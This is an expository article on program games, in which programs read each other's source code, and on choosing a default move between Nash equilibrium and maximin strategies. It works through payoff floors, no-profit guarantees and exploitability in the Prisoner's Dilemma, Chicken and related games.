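# Nash equilibrium as a default move: payoff floors against opponents that can read your program

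## The setting: games played by programs that read each other's code

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. Game theorists have studied such games since the 1980s, mainly because they allow stable cooperation in situations where ordinary game theory predicts none. However, an opposing program can also look for weaknesses in the code it receives and exploit them. A designer therefore has to decide what the program does when it has no particular reason to trust its opponent. One natural choice is to play a Nash equilibrium strategy of the underlying game.

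The same structure arises when different parties deploy AI agents and let each other read the code. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a charity that publishes the code of the AI system that manages its donations. The model doesn't cover parties that keep their systems secret, as trading firms usually do.

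### Payoffs, strategies and equilibrium

A game in strategic form has three ingredients: players, a set of actions for each player, and for each player a payoff function. As Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, define it, a payoff function represents the player's preferences over combinations of everyone's actions, so a player cares about what the others do as well as about the player's own choice. With two players and a handful of actions, a payoff matrix shows the whole game. This is the matrix of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with player 1's payoff first in each cell:

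| | Player 2 cooperates (C) | Player 2 defects (D) |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates (C)** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects (D)** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The 5 is the temptation payoff (T), the 3 is the reward for mutual cooperation (R), the 1 is the payoff for mutual defection (P), and the 0 is the payoff for cooperating when the opponent defects (S). Other numbers would work if they met the general conditions Grim (1997) gives, T > R > P > S and R > ½(S + T). The second condition, which holds here because 3 > 2.5, ensures that players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating.

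A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, and a player's expected payoff is the average of the payoffs in the matrix, weighted by how likely each cell is. Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2, independently, with probability q. Player 1's expected payoff is

```
u1 = 3pq + 0·p(1−q) + 5(1−p)q + 1·(1−p)(1−q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq
```

Moving p from 0 to 1 lowers player 1's payoff by 1 to 2 points, depending on q, while moving q from 0 to 1 raises it by 3 to 4 points. So cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff and raises the other player's by more.

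A best reply to an opponent's strategy is a strategy that earns the highest expected payoff against it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies (σ1*, σ2*), each a best reply to the other, and its Nash payoff (u1*, u2*) is what the two players get when they play it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is the best reply to every strategy, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium and the Nash payoff is (1, 1), although both players would prefer (3, 3).

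Defection is also the maximin strategy of this game, the one whose worst case is best. A cooperator can end up with 0, while a defector gets at least 1. In general the maximin value, or security level, of player 1 is

```
v1 = max over σ1 of [ min over σ2 of u1(σ1, σ2) ]
```

that is, the highest expected payoff player 1 can secure whatever the opponent does. Swapping the order gives the minimax value, the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1 if player 1 replies as well as possible.

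The order looks as if it should matter, and with unmixed actions it does. In matching pennies each player shows one side of a coin; player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. A player 1 who must commit to heads or tails in full view loses 1. If player 2 has to commit first, player 1 wins 1. Mixing closes this gap. Either player can show heads half the time and reveal that plan completely, and the expected payoff is 0 both ways. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the gap always closes in this way for two players with finitely many actions:

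```
max over σ1 of [ min over σ2 of u1(σ1, σ2) ]  =  min over σ2 of [ max over σ1 of u1(σ1, σ2) ]
```

This is the minimax theorem. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the common number is the value of the game. *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) defines it as a number v such that player 1 can guarantee receiving at least v and player 2 can guarantee losing at most v. The theorem concerns a single matrix of numbers, so it applies to player 1's payoffs in any finite two-player game, whatever player 2 wants. v1 is therefore both the most player 1 can guarantee and the lowest payoff to which a purely hostile player 2 can hold player 1.

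For programs with open code, the theorem implies that player 1 can publish a maximin mixture and still secure v1, provided the opponent sees the probabilities but not the result of the random draw.

Equilibrium strategies and maximin strategies coincide in zero-sum games but can differ in other games. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) give games in which both players do better under maximin play than in any Nash equilibrium.

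### The program game

Take any ordinary two-player game and call it the base game. In the program game built on it, two designers each submit a program, neither knowing what the other will submit. A computer runs each program with the other's source code as input, and each program outputs an action or a mixed strategy for the base game. If P1(P2) stands for what program P1 outputs after reading P2, player 1 receives

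```
U1(P1, P2) = u1( P1(P2), P2(P1) )
```

and player 2's payoff works the same way. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe two layers: the agents play the base game, and above it their designers play a game in which the moves are agents. The two simplest agents ignore what they read. CooperateBot always returns C and DefectBot always returns D, so when they meet, CooperateBot's designer gets 0 and DefectBot's gets 5.

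A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the designers' game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. Every Nash equilibrium (σ1*, σ2*) of the base game gives a program equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching programs when one program ignores its input and plays σ1* and the other ignores its input and plays σ2*. For this reason, DefectBot against DefectBot is a program equilibrium. The program game is interesting because it also has equilibria that the base game lacks.

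The rules must also cover programs that never finish. If each program starts by running the other to see what it will do, neither finishes. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) avoids this by using a programming language without loops, so every program halts, and it assigns a large negative payoff to anyone who submits a faulty program. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) limits the running time or the number of steps.

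In *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, Rubinstein (1998) gives each player a default action, which the player takes whenever their machine fails to halt or outputs something other than a legal action. If the two default actions together form a Nash equilibrium of the base game, each player has a machine whose action is a best reply to the action of any machine it meets. His example is the Battle of the Sexes, in which the players want to choose the same action but disagree about which. The payoffs are (2, 1) if both choose a, (1, 2) if both choose b, and zero for each player if they choose differently. If b is the default for both, a machine can run the opponent's machine and copy its action. If two such machines run each other forever, both players default to b, which is again a pair of best replies. If the players have different defaults, no machine always gives a best reply.

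Rubinstein's default action is part of the rules of the game, whereas a default move is part of the program. It is the strategy the program plays whenever its condition for doing something else is not met. The two can be the same action, but the program's designer chooses only the default move.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

The idea has appeared several times. R. Preston McAfee, then at the University of Western Ontario, described it in an unpublished 1984 article, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions". Howard reached the same result independently. He learned of McAfee's work only when his own paper was about to go to print, and he credits it in a closing note.

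Howard started from an old argument about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Anatol Rapoport had argued that two fully rational players in the same position must reason alike and so make the same choice, which means each should cooperate. To examine this without settling what rationality means, Howard replaced the people with programs. He borrowed an image from the economist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players that carry their Gödel numbers (numerical codes for their complete description) on their foreheads. Rubinstein covered the setting in a textbook a decade later. Tennenholtz introduced the name "program equilibrium" and proved a folk theorem about which payoffs such equilibria can reach.

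All of these authors arrive at essentially the same program, which Howard calls MIRROR and later writers call CliqueBot:

```
if the opponent's code is identical to my own code:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate and earn 3 each. If player 2 submits any other program, CliqueBot detects the difference and defects, so player 2 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Both are less than 3, and the same holds for player 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The argument doesn't require repetition, outside enforcement or goodwill.

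Tennenholtz lets a program recognize its own copy by supplying an instruction that compares the two files, but Howard's algorithm does not need one. A program cannot store its full text inside itself, because the program would have to be longer than itself, so Howard stores only half. The algorithm contains a passage in quotation marks and checks that the opponent's code consists of that passage followed by the same passage in quotation marks. The algorithm itself has this form, so it accepts its own copy and rejects everything else. Howard's appendix implements this in under forty lines of BASIC.

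Howard also imagined a tournament with five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect, each playing every other once. On the payoffs above, each defector would collect 9 points and each MIRROR 17, because the MIRRORs earn 3 from one another and give nothing away to the defectors. (Howard's own payoffs are smaller, and his totals are 9 and 13.)

The weakness is that the programs must match character by character. If one designer types an extra space, the comparison fails on both sides and both programs defect, even though they follow the same policy, so each designer gets 1 instead of 3. Howard saw this and predicted a population of nearly identical types that cooperate within a type and defect across types. Reordering the code also breaks the match. Oesterheld points out to Filan that "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" fails to match "if they are different,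 defect, otherwise cooperate". Designers who can talk beforehand may agree on a text, but those who work separately, perhaps years apart, on programs that also do much else, will almost never write the same one.

Howard's partial remedy was to compare only the subroutine each program uses for the game at hand, so the rest of the code could differ. This helps with large programs, but an extra space inside the subroutine still makes the comparison fail.

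### What an opponent can do with the code

In the program game, unlike the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent can make its action depend on the other player's strategy. For example, it can cooperate with most programs but defect whenever it finds CooperateBot's text in the other program's code. Under the strict test that Critch and colleagues use for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program is never exploited if no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates. CooperateBot fails this test, but CliqueBot passes because it cooperates only with a program that is certain to cooperate back.

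Intermediate designs often fail in less obvious ways. Daniel Filan, Oesterheld's interviewer, took part in a tournament where many entrants cooperated with any program containing text that amounted to a promise to cooperate. Oesterheld recalls an earlier contest, from around 2014, in which programs checked one another for particular words; he thinks the winner contained the words and defected anyway. Howard had already described this pattern with a comparison from evolutionary biology. If a gene gives its carriers a green beard and makes them generous to others with green beards, mutants that grow the beard without being generous can exploit them. MIRROR avoids this problem because it checks the whole program, so no program can pass the check and behave differently.

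A program can also lose because it is predictable. Rubinstein describes a machine that no other machine predicts correctly. Whenever the other machine halts with an answer, this one computes that answer and outputs something else. In matching pennies, if it plays the side that wins when the coins differ, it beats every deterministic program that halts against it. A program that outputs the half-and-half mixture is safe from it, because reading the code reveals only the probabilities.

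Playing a best reply to the opponent's action doesn't protect a program either. In the Battle of the Sexes, the machine that copies the opponent's action always plays a best reply, but this lets the opponent choose the outcome. An opponent in the role of player 2 can submit a program that always plays b, collect 2, and leave the copying machine's designer with 1.

The same kind of dependence can also support cooperation. Howard considers a program on a fast computer that has time to forecast a slower opponent's action against it and then plays the same action. The slower program now effectively chooses between mutual cooperation (payoff 3) and mutual defection (payoff 1), so its designer does best to have it cooperate. This requires a speed advantage, because two equally matched programs of this kind would forecast each other forever. Howard notes that giving one of them more steps only creates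 a hierarchy with no highest level.

### The designer's problem

The table gives each program's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma against four opponents, and the lowest payoff that any possible opponent could hold it to.

| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against CliqueBot | Against CliqueBot with an extra space | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
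| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

CliqueBot does at least as well as DefectBot against every opponent in the table. It would do worse against an opponent that cooperates only with DefectBot, since DefectBot would get 5 and CliqueBot would get 1. Apart from such contrived cases, CliqueBot's condition can only help it. If the comparison fails, its last line makes it defect by default. Defecting is the Nash equilibrium strategy in this game, so CliqueBot still gets at least the Nash payoff of 1. The extra space loses it 2 points by preventing cooperation, but never exposes it to a payoff of 0.

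To recover those 2 points, a designer must relax the condition for cooperating so that programs with different code can meet it. Each relaxation gives opposing designers a new condition to try to exploit, as the keyword tournaments showed, and Howard already regarded this as a real difficulty. Later programs test the opponent's behaviour instead of comparing texts. Proof-based programs act on what they can prove about the opponent's move, and simulation-based programs, such as those in Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), act on the result of running the opponent's code.

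## Stating the guarantee: what a payoff floor can promise

CliqueBot never gets less than 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. That payoff is both the most player 1 can secure against a hostile opponent and player 1's payoff in the Nash equilibrium. In other games these two values can differ, and then a program that defaults to an equilibrium strategy protects its designer less than the Prisoner's Dilemma suggests. The designer then has to work out separately how far an opponent can lower the program's payoff and what the opponent gains by doing so.

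### Floor, no-profit guarantee and leak

Let p be player 1's program and let q be any program that player 2 might submit. U1(p, q) and U2(p, q) are expected payoffs, so the guarantees below concern averages, and a program that mixes its actions can do worse in a single match. The security floor of p is the lowest expected payoff that any opponent can hold it to:

```
floor(p) = min over q of U1(p, q)
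```

If opponents can push the payoff ever closer to some value without reaching it, that value is the floor. Player 2's payoffs don't appear in the formula, so a designer can work out a floor without knowing what the opponent wants. The floor is a worst case, so the actual payoff may be higher.

The no-profit guarantee involves both players' payoffs and refers to one particular equilibrium of the base game, with Nash payoff (u1\*, u2\*). Program p has the guarantee if, for every q,

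```
U1(p, q) < u1*   implies   U2(p, q) ≤ u2*
```

An opponent may be able to push p below its Nash payoff, but the opponent can't get more than its own Nash payoff by doing so. *Decision Theories*, a 2012 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives an equivalent condition: for every opponent, either U1(p, q) ≥ u1\* or U2(p, q) ≤ u2\*.

The strict form of the guarantee replaces ≤ with <, so an opponent that pushes p below u1\* always gets less than u2\*. Equivalently, any opponent that gets at least u2\* leaves p with at least u1\*. If some program can get u2\* against p, a designer who simply wants the highest payoff will submit one that gets at least that much, and p then gets at least u1\*. Under the weaker form, the same designer might be indifferent between a program that harms p and one that doesn't.

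When the guarantee fails, the leak measures by how much:

```
leak(p) = max over all q with U1(p, q) < u1*  of  [ U2(p, q) − u2* ]
```

The leak is zero if no opponent can get more than u2\* while holding p below u1\*. Relative to the Nash payoffs of (1, 1) from mutual defection, CooperateBot has a floor of 0 and a leak of 4, because DefectBot gets 5 from it instead of 1. CliqueBot has a floor of 1 and no leak. Its own copy gets more than u2\* when playing against it, but both players get 3. The guarantee only rules out gains that come with a loss to player 1, which leaves room for cooperation.

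### Why an equilibrium strategy caps the opponent's payoff

Suppose p ignores its input and always plays σ1\*. Whatever program player 2 submits, it outputs some strategy σ2 against p, so

```
U2(p, q) = u2(σ1*, σ2) ≤ u2(σ1*, σ2*) = u2*
```

The inequality holds because σ2\* is already a best reply to σ1\*, by the definition of equilibrium. No opponent gets more than u2\* against p, and p therefore has the no-profit guarantee. Reading the code doesn't help the opponent, since all it can learn is that p plays σ1\*, and σ2\* was a best reply to that anyway. (The opponent must not be able to predict p's random draws, as the matching pennies example showed.)

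The proof uses only half of the definition of equilibrium, that σ2\* is a best reply to σ1\*. The other half, that σ1\* is a best reply to σ2\*, means player 1 has no reason to switch. Because both halves hold, two constant programs that play the equilibrium strategies form a program equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves this for equilibria without mixing.

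The proof never uses player 1's payoff u1. The inequality bounds what the opponent receives but puts no lower limit on what player 1 receives. σ1\* is a good choice against σ2\*, but it may be a very bad one if the opponent plays something else. An early post in the *Decision Theories* series advises programmers to "play defense with a Nash equilibrium", and specifies that such a program escapes exploitation only in the sense that neither side gains by switching alone. The post later introduces a program that falls back on an equilibrium strategy and remarks that the "worst-case scenario is a Nash equilibrium", but the fallback guarantees only that player 1 plays its half of an equilibrium. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) warns that a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can get an extremely low payoff if the opponent is irrational or follows a different equilibrium.

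If σ2\* is player 2's only best reply to σ1\*, the constant program also has the strict form, because every other strategy gives player 2 a lower payoff. If there are several best replies, the strict form holds only when each of them gives player 1 at least u1\*. This condition can fail when σ2\* is mixed. Each action in the mixture is a best reply to σ1\*, since otherwise player 2 would drop it, and u1\* is a weighted average of player 1's payoffs from those actions. So unless they all give player 1 the same payoff, at least one gives less than u1\*, and player 2 can choose it without lowering its own payoff.

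Most useful programs don't play σ1\* against everyone. Suppose p plays σ1\* by default but does something else against certain opponents. The cap still holds in every match where p plays σ1\*, because the proof applies to each match separately. A reviewer therefore only has to check the exceptions. The program has the no-profit guarantee if, in each exception, player 1 gets at least u1\* or player 2 gets at most u2\*. CliqueBot's only exception, the match against its own copy, meets this condition.

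### No program has a floor above v1

With two players and private randomness, no program can guarantee u1\* against every opponent when u1\* is greater than the maximin value v1. This holds even if the program reads its opponent's code and changes its play when it recognizes a hostile one.

By the minimax theorem, player 2 has a strategy τ2 that holds player 1 to v1 however well player 1 replies. Suppose player 2 submits a program that ignores its input and always plays τ2. Program p reads this code and outputs some strategy σ1, perhaps after a long and sophisticated analysis, and the result is

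```
U1(p, q) = u1(σ1, τ2) ≤ v1
```

So floor(p) ≤ v1 for every p. Including a threat or an offer of cooperation in p can't raise its floor above v1, because the opposing program does the same thing whatever p contains. A program that always plays a maximin strategy gets at least v1 against every opponent, so its floor is exactly v1, the highest possible floor.

The argument assumes that programs can randomize while they run and that the opponent can't see the result. The tournament in *Decision Theories* gives each program its own independent source of randomness. Critch and colleagues point out that models of program games differ on this. Tennenholtz lets programs randomize at run time. Kalai and colleagues use deterministic programs and let the designers randomize when they choose which one to submit, so an opposing program reads the result of the draw, and the floor player 1 can reach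 may be lower.

The Nash payoff is never below the ceiling. Let μ1 be a maximin strategy for player 1. Since σ1\* is a best reply to σ2\*, it does at least as well against σ2\* as μ1 does, and μ1 gets at least v1 against anything:

```
u1* = u1(σ1*, σ2*) ≥ u1(μ1, σ2*) ≥ v1
```

Hargreaves Heap and Seven mention this inequality as a standard argument for preferring equilibrium play, since every equilibrium gives each player at least the maximin guarantee. But if an equilibrium gives player 1 more than v1, no program can guarantee that payoff.

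The same reasoning limits how low player 1 can cap the opponent's payoff. Player 2 can always submit a constant maximin program and collect at least v2, player 2's own security level, so no program can hold every opponent below v2. An equilibrium default sets the cap at u2\*, which may be higher. In some games, the cap is as low as possible. One example is security games, in which a defender spreads limited protection over several targets and an attacker chooses one to strike. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that every equilibrium strategy for the defender is also a minimax strategy, which minimizes the attacker's best attainable payoff. This result caps the attacker's payoff but does not put a floor under the defender's.

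### The guarantees in Chicken

The game of Chicken separates all these quantities. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can Dare (drive straight on) or Swerve.

| | Player 2 Dares | Player 2 Swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 Dares** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 Swerves** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

A player who always swerves gets 1 or 3. If player 1 dares with any positive probability d, player 1's expected payoff against an opponent that dares is only 1 − d. So v1 = 1, and Swerve is the maximin strategy. By symmetry, v2 = 1.

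The game has three equilibria. In two of them one player dares and the other swerves. In the third each player dares half the time. Against such an opponent, daring gives (0 + 4)/2 = 2 and swerving gives (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so each player is willing to mix. Each of the three gives player 1 a different default:

| Default move, played against everyone | Nash payoff (u1\*, u2\*) | Security floor | Cost to the opponent of imposing the floor | No-profit guarantee |
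|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 4, 1 | 0 | 1 (it gets 0 instead of 1) | strict |
| Swerve | 1, 4 | 1 | none (its best reply already does so) | strict, because no opponent can push it below 1 |
| Half Dare, half Swerve | 2, 2 | 0.5 | none (it gets 2 either way) | holds, but not strict |

The default with the highest Nash payoff has the lowest floor. If the opponent dares against it, both players get 0, which is less than the maximin value. The opponent could have had 1 by swerving, so daring lowers its own payoff and the strict guarantee holds. Against an opponent that dares with probability d, the default gets 4(1 − d) and the opponent gets 1 − d, so player 1 loses four points for each point the opponent gives up.

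That ratio has no upper limit. Suppose the crash payoffs were −1,000 for player 1 and 0.99 for player 2, with the other payoffs unchanged. Dare against Swerve would still be an equilibrium, and a default of Dare would still have the strict no-profit guarantee, but an opponent could lower player 1's payoff by 1,004 points by giving up 0.01 points. The guarantee gives a payoff-maximizing opponent a reason not to do harm, but the reason may be very weak.

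The programs can also crash without malice, if each designer takes Dare from the equilibrium that favours their own player. Both designers have then chosen an equilibrium strategy. Hargreaves Heap and Seven describe this as a general weakness of equilibrium play outside zero-sum games. Strategies from two different equilibria, played against each other, can leave both players below their security levels.

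The half-and-half mixture has a different problem. The opponent gets 2 whether it dares or swerves, but player 1 gets 0.5 if the opponent dares and 3.5 if it swerves. A designer who submits this mixture has a Nash payoff of 2 and a leak of zero, but can't control which of those payoffs player 1 gets. An opponent that is careless, or that slightly prefers to see player 1 do badly, can hold player 1 to 0.5 without reducing its own payoff.

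In Chicken, the best possible floor can conflict with the no-profit guarantee. If p dares with probability d against an opponent that always dares, p gets 1 − d and the opponent gets 4(1 − d). A floor of 1 requires d = 0, which gives the opponent 4. Relative to the mixed equilibrium, the no-profit guarantee requires 4(1 − d) ≤ 2, so d must be at least a half and p gets at most 0.5. The half-and-half mixture already has a floor of 0.5, so no program with that guarantee can have a higher one, however much code it reads. Relative to the equilibrium worth (4, 1), d must be at least three quarters, so the floor can be at most 0.25. A program can have both a floor of 1 and the no-profit guarantee only relative to (1, 4), the equilibrium that is worst for player 1.

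### Naming the equilibrium

A claim of the no-profit guarantee therefore means little without a specified equilibrium. If a program always swerves, an opponent that dares gets 4 and leaves it with 1. The program's leak is 0 relative to (1, 4), 2 relative to the mixed equilibrium, and 3 relative to (4, 1), although its code and floor are the same in all three cases.

*Decision Theories* settles the matter by choosing the equilibrium that is worst for player 1. The series then claims the guarantee for a program that tries to deduce its opponent's action, plays a best reply if it succeeds, and otherwise plays an equilibrium strategy. In the Battle of the Sexes the claim survives the opponent that always plays b and leaves player 1 with 1, because the worst equilibrium gives player 1 no more than that. It doesn't hold in every game, however, as this one shows:

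| | Player 2 plays c | Player 2 plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |

Player 2 prefers c whatever player 1 does, and player 1's best reply to c is a, so the only equilibrium is (a, c), worth 2 to each player. Now suppose player 2 submits a program that always plays d. The best-replying program deduces this and plays b, since 1 is better than 0. It gets 1, less than its Nash payoff of 2, and player 2 gets 3. The leak is 1. Player 2 has gained by committing to d, which would make no sense if the other program couldn't read its code.

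A variant in the series' notes avoids this by leaving the equilibrium strategy only if the best reply is worth more than the default equilibrium. Against the opponent that always plays d, it stays with a. The opponent now gets 1 instead of 3 and has no reason to submit such a program. The variant never leaks if its deductions are correct, because player 1 gets more than u1\* whenever it leaves the equilibrium strategy, and the cap applies whenever it doesn't. The drawback is that it gets 0 against opponents that really do always play d, when it could have had 1. The notes include an example of the same drawback, in which the program accepts only a good result and ends up with nothing.

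### Where the guarantees coincide

In a zero-sum game, a designer can state the guarantee as either the security level or the Nash payoff, because the two are equal. By the minimax theorem, player 2's security level is v2 = −v1. In equilibrium, each player gets at least their security level and the payoffs sum to zero, so u1\* = v1 and u2\* = −v1 in every equilibrium.

Since U2(p, q) = −U1(p, q) for every opponent, an opponent that pushes p below u1\* always gets more than u2\*, by exactly the amount p loses. Hence

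```
leak(p) = v1 − floor(p)
```

A program has no leak if and only if its floor is v1. In that case, no opponent can reduce its payoff below u1\*, and the strict form also holds. A program that always plays σ1\* limits its opponents to at most u2\*, which in a zero-sum game guarantees the program at least v1. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) describes an optimal policy in such games as one that receives at least the value of the game against every opponent.

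In a zero-sum game, it also doesn't matter which equilibrium each player chooses. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) notes that if player 1 takes a strategy from one equilibrium and player 2 takes a strategy from another, the combination is still an equilibrium. In Chicken, two players who do this can crash. A designer whose intuitions come from chess or poker may therefore expect an equilibrium strategy to protect its user's payoff, which it does in those games but often doesn't in others.

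The default has a floor of u1\* exactly when σ1\* is a maximin strategy and u1\* = v1. Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma also meets both conditions, as does Swerve in Chicken for the equilibrium with payoffs (1, 4).

### "Unexploitable" and "exploitability" elsewhere

Writers on program games and writers on zero-sum games measure exploitation differently. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates while the opponent defects. Critch and colleagues use the same test. The test refers to outcomes, not payoffs, so its meaning depends on the game.

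In the Prisoner's Dilemma with deterministic programs, the test amounts to a security floor of at least 1. Player 1 gets less than 1 only by cooperating with a defector, so a program that never does this always gets 1, 3 or 5. The test also amounts to the no-profit guarantee relative to mutual defection, because the only outcome worse for player 1 than mutual defection gives player 2 the temptation payoff of 5. Since the two guarantees coincide here, the Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor example for learning the difference between them.

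A program that passes the test also limits its opponent to 3, because it rules out the outcome worth 5 to the opponent. Duclaux and colleagues use this limit to show that two copies of a proof-based program form a program equilibrium, since each copy gets 3 and a designer who switches to another program can't get more. A program that always defects limits its opponent to the Nash payoff of 1. An unexploitable program can therefore allow its opponent three times the Nash payoff, provided player 1 shares in the gain.

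The test works poorly for programs that mix their actions. It rightly rejects a program that cooperates with a known defector one time in ten, since that program gets 0.9 on average while the defector gets 1.4, which is 0.4 more than it would get from mutual defection. But if the program cooperates with an opponent that cooperates with probability 0.99, the program gets 2.97 on average, almost the full reward for cooperation. One match in a hundred still ends with the program cooperating while the opponent defects, so under a literal reading of the test the opponent has exploited it. For mixed strategies, it is better to state the guarantee in expected payoffs.

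The test doesn't carry over to other games either. In Chicken, with Swerve as cooperation and Dare as defection, an unexploitable program never swerves while its opponent dares. It must therefore crash against an opponent that always dares, so its floor is 0. A program that always swerves fails the test but has the best possible floor.

Researchers who compute strategies for zero-sum games try to reduce "exploitability" towards zero. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* defines it as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff, which is how far the floor falls short of v1. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines it as the opponent's best-reply payoff minus the opponent's equilibrium payoff, which is the leak. In matching pennies, a player 1 who shows heads three times out of four gets −0.5 on average against an opponent that always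 shows tails. The value of the game is 0, so both definitions give an exploitability of 0.5, and they must agree in any zero-sum game.

Some papers measure a pair of strategies rather than a single strategy. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) averages what the two players could gain by switching, which is zero exactly at an equilibrium. If the same player 1 meets an opponent that shows heads half the time, player 1 could gain nothing by switching and player 2 could gain 0.5, so the average is 0.25. With more than two players, *Preference-CFR* (2024) uses the name NashConv for the corresponding measure, because several players may deviate at once.

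Outside zero-sum games, the two single-strategy definitions of exploitability give different answers. In Chicken, the opponent's best reply to a program that always dares earns 1, its equilibrium payoff, so exploitability is 0 if measured by the opponent's gain but 4 if measured by how far player 1 can fall below the Nash payoff. For the half-and-half mixture, the values are 0 and 1.5. A reviewer who reads that an equilibrium default has "zero exploitability" in such a game can take it as a statement about the opponent's gains, but has to work out the security floor separately.

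## Choosing the default move: equilibrium strategy or maximin strategy

A program that always plays an equilibrium strategy limits the opponent's payoff, while one that always plays a maximin strategy guarantees its designer a minimum payoff. Outside zero-sum games these strategies usually differ, so the designer has to choose between them. Three calculations show what the designer gives up with each choice.

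1. Find the equilibria of the base game and the security level v1. A computer can find v1 quickly by linear programming, using only player 1's payoffs. Equilibria depend on both players' payoffs, and Hargreaves Heap and Seven point out that there is no known method for finding mixed equilibria that stays fast as games grow.
2. Find the security floor of each candidate default. The payoff against a mixed strategy is an average of the payoffs against single actions, so it is enough to try the opponent's actions one at a time and take the lowest result.
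3. For each opposing action that pushes the default below u1\*, compare what the opponent gets with the most it could get against the same default. If there is no difference, the opponent can do harm for free.

### A game where the equilibrium strategy is riskier

In this game, player 1 wants to match (Top with Left, Bottom with Right), and player 2 wants to avoid a match, preferably by reaching the cell worth 3.

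| | Player 2 plays Left | Player 2 plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays Top** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1 plays Bottom** | 0, 3 | 1, 0 |

No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because one player would always gain by switching. Suppose player 1 plays Top with probability p. Player 2 gets 3(1 − p) from Left and p from Right, and is willing to mix only if these payoffs are equal, so p = 3/4 and player 2 gets 3/4. Player 1 is willing to mix only if player 2 plays Left half the time, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1/2. The Nash payoff is therefore (1/2, 3/4).

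For the security level, player 1 gets p against Left and 1 − p against Right. The smaller of these is largest at p = 1/2, so v1 = 1/2, the same as the Nash payoff. The mixtures that produce these two equal numbers are different, and so are their results as defaults:

| Default move | Payoffs against Left | Payoffs against Right | Security floor | Most the opponent can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mixture (3/4 Top) | 3/4, 3/4 | 1/4, 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
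| Maximin mixture (1/2 Top) | 1/2, 3/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |

An opponent that always plays Right reduces the equilibrium default's payoff to 1/4, half its Nash payoff, and still gets 3/4 itself. The maximin default gets 1/2 against any opponent. Because no opponent can push it lower, it also has the strict no-profit guarantee. Its only drawback by these measures is that an opponent can earn 3/2 against it, twice the opponent's Nash payoff. That matters to a designer who competes with the opponent for something outside the game, but it doesn't reduce player 1's payoff in the game.

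The equilibrium mixture makes Left and Right equally good for player 2, so it depends only on player 2's payoffs. The maximin mixture makes them equally good for player 1, so it depends only on player 1's payoffs. This difference matters when a designer is unsure of the opponent's payoffs. Suppose the 3 in the matrix is really a 2. Against the default of 3/4 Top, player 2 now gets 1/2 from Left and 3/4 from Right, so an opponent who is simply maximizing its own payoff plays Right and leaves player 1 with 1/4. Player 2 would get 2/3 in the true equilibrium, so the misjudged default has a leak of 1/12. The maximin default is unaffected.

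An error in the other direction helps player 1. If the 3 is really a 4, Left is player 2's best reply to the same default, and player 1 gets 3/4. A designer who knows the payoffs exactly can get the same effect by playing Top slightly less often than in equilibrium, say 74% of the time. Left then gives player 2 0.78 and Right gives 0.74, so an opponent that reads the code and maximizes its payoff plays Left. Player 1 gets 0.74, compared with 0.5 from either the maximin default or the equilibrium. But the floor is only 0.26, and an opponent can hold player 1 to it by playing Right, which lowers its own payoff by 0.04. The default also has a small leak of 0.01, because an opponent that plays Left slightly less than half the time gets almost 0.76 while holding player 1 just below 1/2.

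Aumann and Maschler (1972) included a game like this one in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, a paper mainly about zero-sum games. Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, gives a strategically equivalent version of their game, with payoffs (5, 1) and (1, 5) in the top row and (1, 13) and (5, 1) in the bottom row. Multiplying every payoff in the matrix above by four and adding one gives these numbers. On Ismail's scale, the equilibrium is worth 3 to player 1 and 4 to player 2, and each player's maximin mixture guarantees that player the same amount, which agrees with the calculation here.

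### The case for maximin, and the reply

The economist John Harsanyi called such games "unprofitable", because the equilibrium gives neither player more than they could secure alone. In the game above, this is also true of player 2, who can secure 3/4 by playing Left a quarter of the time. Harsanyi argued that rational players should use their maximin strategies in these games. In an example from 1964 that Hargreaves Heap and Seven work through, player 1 gets 1.5 at the equilibrium and can secure the same amount with the maximin strategy, but the equilibrium strategy gets only 0.4 if the opponent picks the wrong action.

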